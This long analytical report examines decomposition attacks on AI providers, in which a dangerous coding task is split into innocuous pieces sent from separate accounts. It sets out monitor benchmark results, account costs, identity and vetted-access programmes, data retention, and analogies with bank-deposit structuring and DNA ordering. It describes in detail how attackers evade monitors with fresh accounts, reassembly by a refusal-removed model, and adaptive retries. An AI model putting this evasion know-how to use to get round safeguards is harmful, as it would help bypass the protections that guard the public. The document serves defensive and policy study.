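How many benign requests a provider must block to prevent these attacks depends on whether it can recognise the innocent users. In the set of 91 tasks that Sun and colleagues built, the pieces matched 11,393 benign requests in total. Counting only the piece of each task with the fewest matches leaves 1,998. If every request comes from an account that the provider has never seen, full protection means blocking all 1,998, or 17.54% of the total. If the provider is willing to block only 1% of the total, or about 114 requests, the attack success rate stays at 94% or higher.

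At the other extreme, all the innocent requests for a piece come from one group that the provider recognises, such as a company whose staff regularly ask for it, while the attacker uses a new account. The provider can then block the first request for the chosen piece from any unfamiliar group and allow that group's later requests. This stops an attacker who tries only once. Each innocent group loses one request, 91 in total, or 0.80% of the matched benign requests. Full protection therefore blocks about 22 times as many innocent requests when the provider cannot recognise innocent users.

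The researchers also simulated 1,800 arrangements between these extremes. In one large set, with wrongful blocks limited to 1%, the median attack success was 80%, and most results fell between 36% and 91%. The arrangements were random, so the results show how much grouping matters but not where a real service would fall. Repeated attempts remove most of the remaining protection. Even when innocent users are fully recognisable, attack success at the 1% limit rises to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

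### The test on 91 tasks

To compare working monitors with the theory, Sun and colleagues started with 500 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They used nine to develop the procedure. DeepSeek models served as the provider's models and refused all the other 491 when asked directly. The attacker used a Qwen model with its refusals removed. A task qualified only if the Qwen model failed to complete it alone but could split it and assemble DeepSeek's answers into a program that passed every test.

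That left 262 tasks. The researchers kept the 91 that had at least ten matched benign requests for every piece. Language models wrote these requests, and the researchers included a request only if its answer passed the same software tests as the attacker's piece. For unrelated traffic, they used 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from WildChat.

The researchers capped wrongful blocking at 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones, then compared ten policies, including one with no defence. They calibrated the monitors on one set of tasks and tested them on others, including tasks from 11 families of related tasks that had not been used to develop the defences. The table shows the results for a single attempt at each piece.

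| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked | Attack success, new families | Matched benign requests blocked, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a harm classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.32% |
| *TwinGate* | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
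| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 64.73% |
| Judge with descriptions of dangerous tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 48.6% | 19.04% |
| Ledger of neutral summaries | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% | 83.5% | 4.56% |
| Exact knowledge of every piece | 0% | 22.34% | 0% | 25.49% |

No policy stopped many attacks while staying within the limits. The best policy within those limits, the running summary, let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On the new families it stopped nearly every attack, but only by blocking almost two-thirds of the matched benign requests.

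Poor calibration was only part of the problem. For the monitors with adjustable settings, attack success at the 1% limit was still 96% even with the best settings for the new families, chosen in hindsight. Reducing it to 60% required blocking about 10% of the matched benign requests.

The monitor with exact knowledge never misunderstands a request, so its failures come from not knowing who combines the answers. When it added up the pieces received by all accounts together and withheld any piece that would complete a task, it stopped every attack. But it also blocked between a fifth and a quarter of the matched benign requests, because it treated strangers as if they were one person. When it kept a separate total for each account, it blocked no matched benign requests but stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new account for each piece. Keeping a total for each real person would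 have stopped every attack without any wrongful blocks, but the provider has no record of which accounts belong to whom.

### Synthetic tasks and weak monitors

The attack success rates of 100% are much higher than someone attempting a new task of this kind would achieve, even with no monitor in place. An attack counts as successful once the attacker has received every piece, and the researchers had already discarded almost half of the 491 tasks because the pieces didn't work or didn't fit together.

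The test is also poor evidence about the best monitor a provider could build. Four of the monitors relied on a small model with two billion parameters, which read only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched benign requests opened with a long background passage, so the model almost never reached the request itself. *TwinGate* read even less, about 4% of a typical request. Even after the researchers repaired its input, *TwinGate* gave nearly all the relevant requests almost the same score, so no setting blocked anything while staying within both limits.

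A better monitor would probably beat these results, but the improvement would be limited if the requests contain no clue to the attacker. Sun and colleagues calculate that protecting a quarter of the 91 tasks would require blocking 2.23% of the matched benign requests. Within the 1% limit, even a monitor with perfect understanding would therefore leave average attack success above 75%.

That calculation still depends on how many innocent people want each piece, which the study didn't measure. The number of matched benign requests reflects how many usable variations the researchers generated, so 17.54% is not an estimate for any real service. The researchers also kept only tasks with at least ten matched benign requests for every piece, which excluded any task with a piece that almost nobody else wants.

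Blocking such a piece would cause very few wrongful blocks. If the third task in the earlier example had a piece that no innocent person ever requested, the provider could protect that task without any wrongful blocks, and D for the other two would be 30. Fifteen wrongful blocks would then halve attack success on those two tasks instead of reducing it by a quarter. Some dangerous projects may well include a piece like this. Programming tasks are convenient to test automatically, but they may be unusually hard to protect because ordinary programmers request such a wide variety of code.

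Full protection also requires blocking fewer benign requests when several dangerous tasks need the same piece, since one block then disrupts all of them. In the main calculation, the tasks have no pieces in common. When the researchers assumed that 80% of the pieces were shared, full protection required blocking 13.41% of the matched benign requests instead of 17.54%, which is still far above the 1% limit.

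### Do attackers' requests look innocent?

The experiment doesn't answer this question, because the researchers built the answer into its design. For each piece of the attack, they used the original attack request and each of its matched benign requests in turn as the attacker's request, so the monitors could not identify the attacker by quirks in the original wording. This design also largely predetermined the finding that, across 1,381 settings, the monitors typically blocked attack requests only about 1.03 times as often as matched benign ones.

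Some evidence suggests that wording alone may not reveal which requests come from an attacker. The word-pattern monitor at first distinguished the original attack requests from the matched benign ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.9999), but it was relying on a background passage that appeared only in the benign requests. After the researchers deleted that passage, the monitor's AUC fell to 0.49, and the other monitors also did little better than chance. The monitors could still identify which requests supplied a piece of a dangerous task, but not which of those requests came from the attacker.

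In a separate check, the attack requests did carry a signal that the monitors could learn. Two simple monitors cut the success rate of first attempts to about 9% and 0% where they stayed within the limit on matched benign requests. The pessimistic result therefore depends on the attacker leaving no signal that monitors can use.

Sun and colleagues let the provider use timing and technical data, but they assume that the attacker can prevent these data from linking the accounts. That is more plausible for a patient person with a few questions than for a group running an automated break-in. Many real attackers are not that careful, as the Talos logs and the distillation networks show.

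### The supply of new accounts

The attacker in this threat model can open any number of unconnected accounts. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, under realistic conditions, a network cannot prevent one participant from posing as many unless a central authority certifies identities. An AI provider is a central authority, so it could demand stronger proof of identity, though this would also keep out some legitimate users.

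Limiting how many questions each account can ask doesn't solve the problem either. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) proves a version of this for accounts that query a shared collection of documents. If k accounts can each ask n questions and pool the answers, they can learn exactly what one account with kn questions could. For example, six accounts limited to ten questions each can learn as much as one account limited to 60.

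New accounts do cost something, but often less than a provider would expect. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, study services that require a resource for each account, such as a verified phone number. One number can often verify several accounts. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has other costs of c, then

cost per account = K + c with separate numbers, or K/m + c when every number is fully used.

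Suppose a phone number costs $1 and supports five accounts, and each account has 10 cents in other costs. Five accounts cost $5.50 with separate numbers but only $1.50 with a shared one, so a provider that assumed separate numbers would overestimate the attacker's costs by a factor of 3.7. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that this factor ranged from 1.6 to 4.3.

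This discount is less useful to someone splitting a dangerous project, because accounts that share a phone number can be linked. Maleki and colleagues cite an earlier study of phone-verified Google accounts, in which 58% of the abusive accounts were tied to numbers used for five or more accounts. An attacker who wants to avoid that link has to pay for separate numbers or share a number with many strangers.

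But an attacker who needs only a few pieces can afford separate numbers. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests on the new families, the attacker could make up to five attempts at each piece and used a new account for every attempt. Campaigns still needed only 3.5 to 5.4 accounts on average, which would cost less than $6 at $1.10 each. The price of accounts is therefore a much greater obstacle to operations that need thousands of them, and assuming that accounts are free is close enough to the truth for a small project.

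### Why some monitors still catch distributed attacks

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an online monitor that caught about two-thirds of distributed attacks while blocking 1.47% of innocent conversations. *TwinGate*, which Bowen Sun also led, caught 77% of harmful projects with a false positive rate under 0.2%. These results don't contradict the bound, because both the attacks and the innocent traffic were different.

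The attacks left clues. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say their monitor helps when the pieces leave "enough repeated, semantically related evidence". In terms of the two-worlds argument, the records then make a single attacker more likely than a group of strangers. The red-teamers' repeated attempts added to that evidence, whereas Sun and colleagues assume that the provider learns nothing about the sender from a blocked request.

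The innocent traffic in those two tests was also easier to tell apart from the attacks, because the researchers did not deliberately include people who wanted the same pieces as the attacker. When Liao and colleagues added similar-looking questions to their own test, their search model became less accurate.

The earlier tests also measured false positives across all innocent traffic, which can flatter a monitor. In one of Sun and colleagues' replays, matched benign requests made up 0.061% of the innocent traffic. The monitor with exact knowledge blocks 25.49% of them and nothing else, so its overall false positive rate would be

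0.00061 × 0.2549 ≈ 0.016%,

or about one innocent request in 6,400. By that measure it looks better than either of the earlier monitors, even though it turns away a quarter of the requests from people who need those pieces for legitimate work.

The researchers chose the 1% limit, and some providers might accept a much higher one for the few most dangerous projects. A higher limit would be harder to justify for ordinary programming, because the provider would be withholding common kinds of code from its customers.

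The earlier designs may perform better than they did in Sun and colleagues' comparison. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor failed in that test, but the version tested used the small judging model and the 400-character excerpts, and the researchers calibrated it on only one kind of task. The original might still catch some misuse on a real service.

The bound doesn't apply when the provider can follow one attacker's requests, as in the tests by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues and the tests of TurnGate. The monitors in those tests still make mistakes because they misjudge requests, but better models can reduce these errors.

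How much of the problem the bound covers depends on how many innocent people in real traffic want each critical piece, and how many of them use accounts that the provider already recognises. Public collections of conversations don't show who pools answers, and they don't reliably show which accounts belong together. Providers could at least count the requests for a given piece and check how old the requesting accounts are.

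## What do identity checks and controlled access add?

Identity checks and controlled access give a provider facts about the person asking, which the text of a request rarely contains. They make it harder to run many accounts or to get plainly dangerous help anonymously. They do much less to stop someone who needs only a few ordinary answers, and nothing to stop an attacker who runs a model on their own computer.

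Sun and colleagues proved that a provider needs such extra evidence, and they name three possible sources: reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, and control over how people use the answers. Providers now have partial versions of all three.

### Linking accounts to a person

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that usually takes less than five minutes. The user shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, runs the check and holds the images.

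If a provider did this for everyone and compared the results, it could keep one history per person, however many accounts that person opened. In the salary example, the nosy colleague's questions from three accounts would all appear in one history. Such a history would have stopped every attack in Sun and colleagues' tests.

Current checks are far from that. Anthropic asks for ID only in some situations, such as when a user wants certain capabilities, so someone who asks for ordinary code may never have to show it. Matching a face to a passport also doesn't find that person's other accounts. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is, and doesn't explain whether this includes comparing accounts. And no ID check can reveal that several real people are pooling their answers, because three accomplices with their own passports look the same as three employees who have never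 met.

A verified account is also worth stealing or buying, so OpenAI requires individuals in its cybersecurity programme to log in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the ID check connects a person to the account, and the key protects the account at later logins. The key also makes the account much harder to share because, unlike a password, it can't be copied.

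Identification deters only people who care about being caught. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite the man who set off an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT several separate questions. He died at the scene. A verified name on the account might have helped investigators, but it probably wouldn't have stopped him.

### Making new accounts expensive

In Sun and colleagues' tests, a campaign needed about five accounts, which would cost less than $6 at $1.10 each. If every account instead required a different verified person, and people charged $50 to lend their identity, five accounts would cost $250. The 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's distillation network would cost $269,000 instead of about $5,900.

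The $50 price is invented, but whatever the exact figure, a high price per account hurts large operations most. A determined group can afford $250 for five accounts. For a small project, the bigger obstacle may be recruiting four other people, any of whom could reveal the plan.

A cost per account also makes it more expensive for attackers to learn from refusals if they have to buy a new identity after each block. When Sun and colleagues let an attacker adapt using only which requests the monitor allowed or blocked, it succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never adapted.

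Providers can also treat new accounts more strictly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that new developer accounts would lose a feature that distillers had used to extract the model's private reasoning. Existing accounts kept it for the time being so that customers could adjust their software. But such a rule makes old accounts more valuable, and a patient attacker can open accounts months ahead or buy them from someone else.

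### Vetted access for cybersecurity

In vetted access, a provider offers some kinds of help only to people it has checked. This lets it withhold a dangerous piece from the public while turning away fewer innocent people. Suppose 1,000 innocent people want that piece and the provider can't tell them from an attacker. Blocking it for everyone turns away all 1,000. If 900 of them have been vetted, the provider can block everyone else and turn away only the other 100.

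*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that providers detect requests they can't judge from the text alone, then use verified facts about the user to decide whether to answer. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) similarly argues that risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as on the model.

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 and said in April that it was expanding to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was more restrictive at first, giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It opened access to 150 more in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Both companies now have tiered access.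 OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, with access to specialised models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
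| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

These schemes are useful because applicants have to supply facts that someone else can check. In the Talos logs, attackers often got help just by claiming to have permission. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can cite its listing in a professional register or a recognised accreditation. Smaller firms need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

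But the review covers the organisation, not each job it later does. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority approves every test in advance, and Anthropic mostly has to take its word for that. A dishonest employee of an honest firm would pass the review. The limits on user numbers reduce this risk, as does the rule that participants normally let Anthropic retain their requests and check them for misuse. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain prohibited in every tier.

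Both companies also restrict who can receive the answers, which is the closest they come to Sun and colleagues' third measure. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak or share access with outsiders. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on behalf of clients, but in the main arrangement the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Without such rules, one vetted firm could relay requests for hundreds of unvetted customers. OpenAI acknowledges that it may know less about the user and their purpose when a request comes through another company's platform.

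Vetted access has a basic weakness against decomposition because it covers only the help that the provider has recognised as dangerous and restricted. Anthropic tells developers that they don't need approval for everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws. Sun and colleagues built their tasks from ordinary programming requests, and an attacker who needs only those never has to seek approval. Vetting works better against projects with at least one piece that looks dangerous by itself, as the 2025 espionage campaign had.

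### Vetted access for biology

The biology programmes are stricter. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organisations. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The terms cover controls against misuse by the customer's staff, including a named person who oversees access. The customer must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

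OpenAI gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects through a separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, but it still blocks anything associated with weapons.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and the first participants had enrolled by August 2026. That month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development, leaving researchers in biology and chemistry with the less capable Opus models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for access to that model's advanced capabilities.

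Vetting probably works better in biology than in programming. Far fewer people need the restricted help, and most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them. Biologists also tend to plan experiments weeks ahead, so a slow approval harms them less than it would harm someone defending a network during an attack.

### Who is shut out

Some exclusions are deliberate. OpenAI turns down applicants under 18, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Neither company offers its cybersecurity programme to individuals on a free plan. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tiers, even though some of them do the same work as a company's testing team. Biologists without an institution can't use OpenAI's biology programmes at all.

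Practical requirements put other people at a disadvantage. Anthropic's identity check rejects digital IDs and temporary paper ones. OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a physical security key, and Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that such keys may be unavailable in some countries and awkward for people with limited vision or dexterity.

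Verification mistakes can be hard to correct. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak accounts because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited the users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain which check led to it. Verification can also delay access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says Red Team decisions are taking longer because of demand.

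Governments can also decide who gets access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time. The government later lifted the restriction, but Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to US organisations when it released that model in September. A defender in another country could therefore meet every professional requirement and still not get access.

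### Sharing between providers

Even perfect identification within one company doesn't help if the attacker sends each piece to a different company. Suppose two databases with different owners hold copies of the same pay records. Somebody asks one for the average of all five salaries and the other for the average of four, then uses the two answers to work out the fifth salary. Each owner can audit every question sent to their own database and find nothing wrong. The owners would have to compare the questions they received to notice the problem.

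AI companies already share some information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the exchange as a way to share intelligence about threats involving AI agents.

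Governments can bring together evidence from several companies too. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. These models come from four companies, so no single developer's records could have covered all of this activity.

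Sharing of this kind works well for large campaigns because each company has something to report that the others can look for, such as a banned account, a payment card or the address of a proxy service. But in a small split project, each provider may have answered only one or two ordinary questions, and so have nothing suspicious to share. To connect those questions, the companies would have to exchange data about customers they don't suspect, or compare the requests themselves. Nothing in the announced plans suggests that they intend to do this for ordinary traffic, and it would considerably reduce customers' privacy.

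Attackers also get some data from accounts they don't control. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct distillation may be simple enough to stop, but buying conversations from third parties remains hard to prevent. Those conversations may come from real customers with genuine IDs.

### What happened when people split bank deposits

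Banks have dealt with splitting for decades. US rules require a bank to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If the bank knows that one person is behind several cash deposits on the same business day, it must add them together. Two deposits of $6,000 therefore count as one of $12,000. In effect, the bank runs a simple stateful monitor that adds up deposits by customer, and it has to verify each customer's identity.

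People can still make smaller deposits on different days or at different banks. Splitting transactions to avoid the report has been a federal crime since 1986, even if the money came from a legal source. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew that splitting was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later that year. Prosecutors still have to prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

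Financial institutions filed about 20.8 million large-cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year. They also filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports, which are how banks usually flag deposits that stay just under the limit.

Evidence on how useful the reports are is mixed. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. It estimated that 72% had used bank reports of any type, including those on suspicious activity, in investigations between 2015 and 2018. In 2024 GAO found that law enforcement had looked at only about 5% of the large-cash reports filed over the previous decade. The $10,000 limit for these reports dates from the early 1970s and would have been about $73,000 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. GAO calculated that raising the limit to match inflation would have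 eliminated roughly nine in ten reports.

Neither finding measures how many crimes the reports prevented. One report in a thousand may be very valuable to an investigator, and people may avoid banks because they know about the rule. But 5% is low enough to suggest that much of the data collection could end with little loss to investigators.

The rule against splitting also caught many people who had done nothing else wrong. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money over split deposits, and found that the money came from a legal source in about nine out of ten. A shopkeeper might keep deposits under $10,000 because the shop's insurance covers no more cash than that. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019. Criminals did split deposits, but so did people with legal money, much as security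 testers send requests that look like an attack.

A similar ban on splitting AI requests to get around safeguards would give providers and prosecutors clear grounds to act once they had found an attacker, but it would do little to help them find one. A series of $9,500 deposits suggests a motive because the limit is well known, but a question about network settings gives no sign of one, and there is no set total that such questions could exceed.

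### Split orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a problem closer to that of AI providers. Many check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and check the customer. But each company sees only its own orders, so someone could try to buy a dangerous sequence in pieces from several suppliers.

In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a test of this, conducted with the FBI's knowledge. They ordered pieces related to a controlled pathogen from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the orders. The suppliers broke no law, and nobody made anything dangerous. The researchers had also disguised some of the orders, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. Still, screening by individual suppliers failed in nearly every case, and no supplier could see the orders placed with the others.

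The US government was already tightening its policy. A White House framework of April 2024 required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for a system that would let suppliers share data to identify fraudulent or malicious customers.

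Sharing customer data would stop a buyer rejected by one supplier from going to the next. It wouldn't necessarily expose a buyer whom every supplier had accepted. To find that buyer, someone would have to compare the orders themselves. AI companies face the same gap when they share only their findings about known attackers.

### Where the comparisons fail

Banks and DNA suppliers have advantages that AI providers lack. A bank needs a licence to operate and must by law identify its customers and keep records. DNA comes from a limited number of companies, which have to send a physical product to an address. Governments can therefore insist on checks at these points.

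A text answer is cheap and leaves no such trail. Mythos 5.2 is one of the most closely guarded models available, and a 1,000-token answer from it costs four cents at its starting price of $40 per million output tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce). The recipient can copy the answer for free, pass it to someone else, or find an equivalent in a textbook. A provider also can't add up requests in ordinary language the way a bank adds up dollars, because the requests have no common unit.

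The largest gap in these controls is that anyone can download some capable models and run them privately. No provider sees those requests, so there is no account to verify, no history to examine and nothing to share with other companies.

An attacker can use a downloadable model to combine a guarded model's answers, and GLM-5.3's results in DecompBench suggest that some attackers could manage without the guarded model. Strict identity checks could push more attackers towards downloadable models, and those attackers would then stop leaving evidence in the providers' records.

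Controlled access can therefore deny an attacker only the abilities that guarded models have and downloadable ones don't. This difference in ability varies by subject and changes with each release, so a provider has to keep reviewing which kinds of help it restricts. Once a downloadable model gives the same help, attackers can use that model instead, and the restriction mostly burdens people who are willing to show their ID.

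## What does judging requests together cost in privacy?

To judge requests together, a provider has to keep them, usually for about a month. Nearly everyone in those records is innocent, and because this kind of misuse is very rare, so is nearly everyone a monitor flags. Providers can reduce the intrusion by automating the review or by leaving the records with the customer. But the methods that best protect individuals' privacy also hide anyone who is splitting up a dangerous project.

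### What providers keep

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, both companies keep a consumer's conversation until the user deletes it, then normally erase it from their systems within 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) and OpenAI describe different terms for businesses that connect their own software to the models.

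| Service | Ordinary conversations | Reasons for keeping them longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Security or legal duties |
| OpenAI models in customers' own software | Up to 30 days by default | Legal duties, or protecting the service or other people |
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | A flag for breaking the rules: up to two years for the text, seven for the safety scores |
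| Claude's Fable and Mythos models, business customers | 30 days by default | A safety investigation or legal duties |

Keeping flagged conversations longer helps investigators recognise an attacker who returns. But an automated flag is only a suspicion, so a false alarm could keep an innocent person's deleted conversation for two years instead of 30 days. Deleting every conversation after 30 days would avoid this, but the record would never contain all of a project that takes three months.

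Users can limit how much of their conversations AI companies store, but they can't prevent storage entirely. OpenAI may keep a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety. In March 2025, Google said that it saved Gemini conversations for up to 72 hours even when the user had turned off the activity setting (Google, 2025). If human reviewers had read a conversation, Google kept it for up to three years, separately from the user's account. Those periods may have changed, but Google (2026) still says that human reviewers may help protect the company, its users and the public when the setting is off.

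A court can also override a provider's promise to delete chats. In 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumer chats that users had deleted. That duty ended in September 2025, but OpenAI still lists legal requirements among its reasons for delaying deletion. The order could not recover chats OpenAI had never stored.

### Who reads the records, and when the police hear of them

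OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and outside contractors to read consumer chats for four purposes: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping a user who asks for support, handling legal matters, and improving its models if the user hasn't opted out. It logs every access.

One flag can expose much more than one message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that trained reviewers assess flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. This makes the decision fairer, because the context may show that an alarming sentence came from a novel, but it also exposes the novel to a human reviewer.

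Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes stricter rules for handling the conversations of business customers who used to have no-storage agreements. By default, no employee can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in particular circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

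Anthropic and OpenAI (2025) require a valid legal demand before giving user data to governments, except in emergencies that threaten someone's life or physical safety. OpenAI also contacts the police on its own initiative when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

A Canadian case shows how hard that threshold is to set. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account for possible violence. Human reviewers banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. The following February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had since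 made its criteria more flexible and would now refer such an account. OpenAI found a second account belonging to the same person only after the name became public.

The case is evidence for linking accounts and keeping records of past violations, although it did not depend on split requests. It also shows that after a tragedy, a provider can lower its threshold for calling the police while it still has the earlier conversations in storage. A lower threshold may save lives, but it will also send police to more people who would never have hurt anyone, and we can't tell how many from one case.

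### Customers with no-storage agreements

Some organisations handle medical files, legal advice or trade secrets that they may not leave with an outside company. OpenAI offers approved customers zero data retention, under which it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers once it has processed a request. (It makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for review.)

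A per-request check can work under such an agreement because it needs the request only while the model is answering, but a stateful monitor can't, since the first piece is gone by the time the second arrives. Misuse can also come through honest customers. A hospital or bank may give thousands of employees access, and a software company may pass on requests from people the AI provider has never vetted. OpenAI makes customers with these agreements responsible for their own users' conduct.

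In June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention as a standard option for its most capable models and began keeping customers' requests to those models for 30 days. It argued that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an Anthropic risk report in which the company predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

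OpenAI did not follow. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that serious risks may be visible only across interactions, but proposes to find them without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. In its system, called Private Safety Processing:

1. The customer's conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls.
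2. Automated software examines related conversations together.
3. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, but none of the text.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act, and the customer can investigate using its own records or share some of them in an appeal.

Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar design in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers will be able to store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems will analyse a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer's staff, without Anthropic's employees needing to read anything. While Anthropic phases in the system, eligible customers can temporarily use Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work.

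These designs answer a large part of the objection from regulated businesses. A bank's own lawyers can review a warning about privileged documents that outsiders aren't allowed to see. Monitoring may also protect the customer, since Anthropic reports that some attackers use credentials stolen from businesses. But as The Stack pointed out, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The records are now on the customer's servers instead of Anthropic's, where a court could presumably still demand them.

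Moving the records also makes some investigations harder. If the customer is the attacker, a warning sent to the customer goes to the wrong person. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI also receives a signal, but its investigators would know only the category and severity of the activity. Neither announcement explains how the software would connect one piece in a bank's storage with another in a hospital's. Connecting them would require some information about both customers to reach the same place.

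OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a particular customer's use of a model, after written notice, and keep encrypted records that people don't normally review. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let people read it. Neither company's new system covers consumers, so someone discussing an illness on a personal ChatGPT account has weaker protection than a company discussing its marketing.

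### 66 correct alarms and 147,000 false ones

The number of innocent people affected depends mainly on how rare misuse is. Suppose a provider receives 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. In one test, the online monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built caught 65.8% of attacks and blocked 1.47% of innocent conversations. At those rates:

correct alarms = 100 × 0.658 ≈ 66

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.0147 ≈ 147,000

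Only about one alarm in 2,200 is correct. For half to be correct at the same recall, the monitor could flag at most one innocent conversation in about 152,000.

These figures are illustrative. The study measured recall for whole attacks, not single conversations. If each attack took five conversations, the 100 harmful ones would make up 20 attacks, and the monitor would catch about 13. It would probably also make fewer mistakes on conversations about recipes and holidays than on the coding work in the test's traffic. Misuse in this example is a thousand times rarer than in the test, so a sensible provider would use a stricter threshold and accept lower recall.

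Another review can remove most false alarms. The monitor's 1.47% already includes a second check by its own judging model, so a further review would need a stronger model, a person or new information. Suppose each extra stage keeps 90% of correct alarms and only 1% of false ones.

| Stage | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor | 66 | 147,000 | 0.04% |
| After a second review | 59 | 1,470 | 3.9% |
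| After a third review | 53 | 15 | 78% |

At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 24,500 hours to read all the monitor's alarms, but only about 255 hours to read those left after an automated second review. Human review of rare misuse is therefore practical only if software discards nearly all the alarms first.

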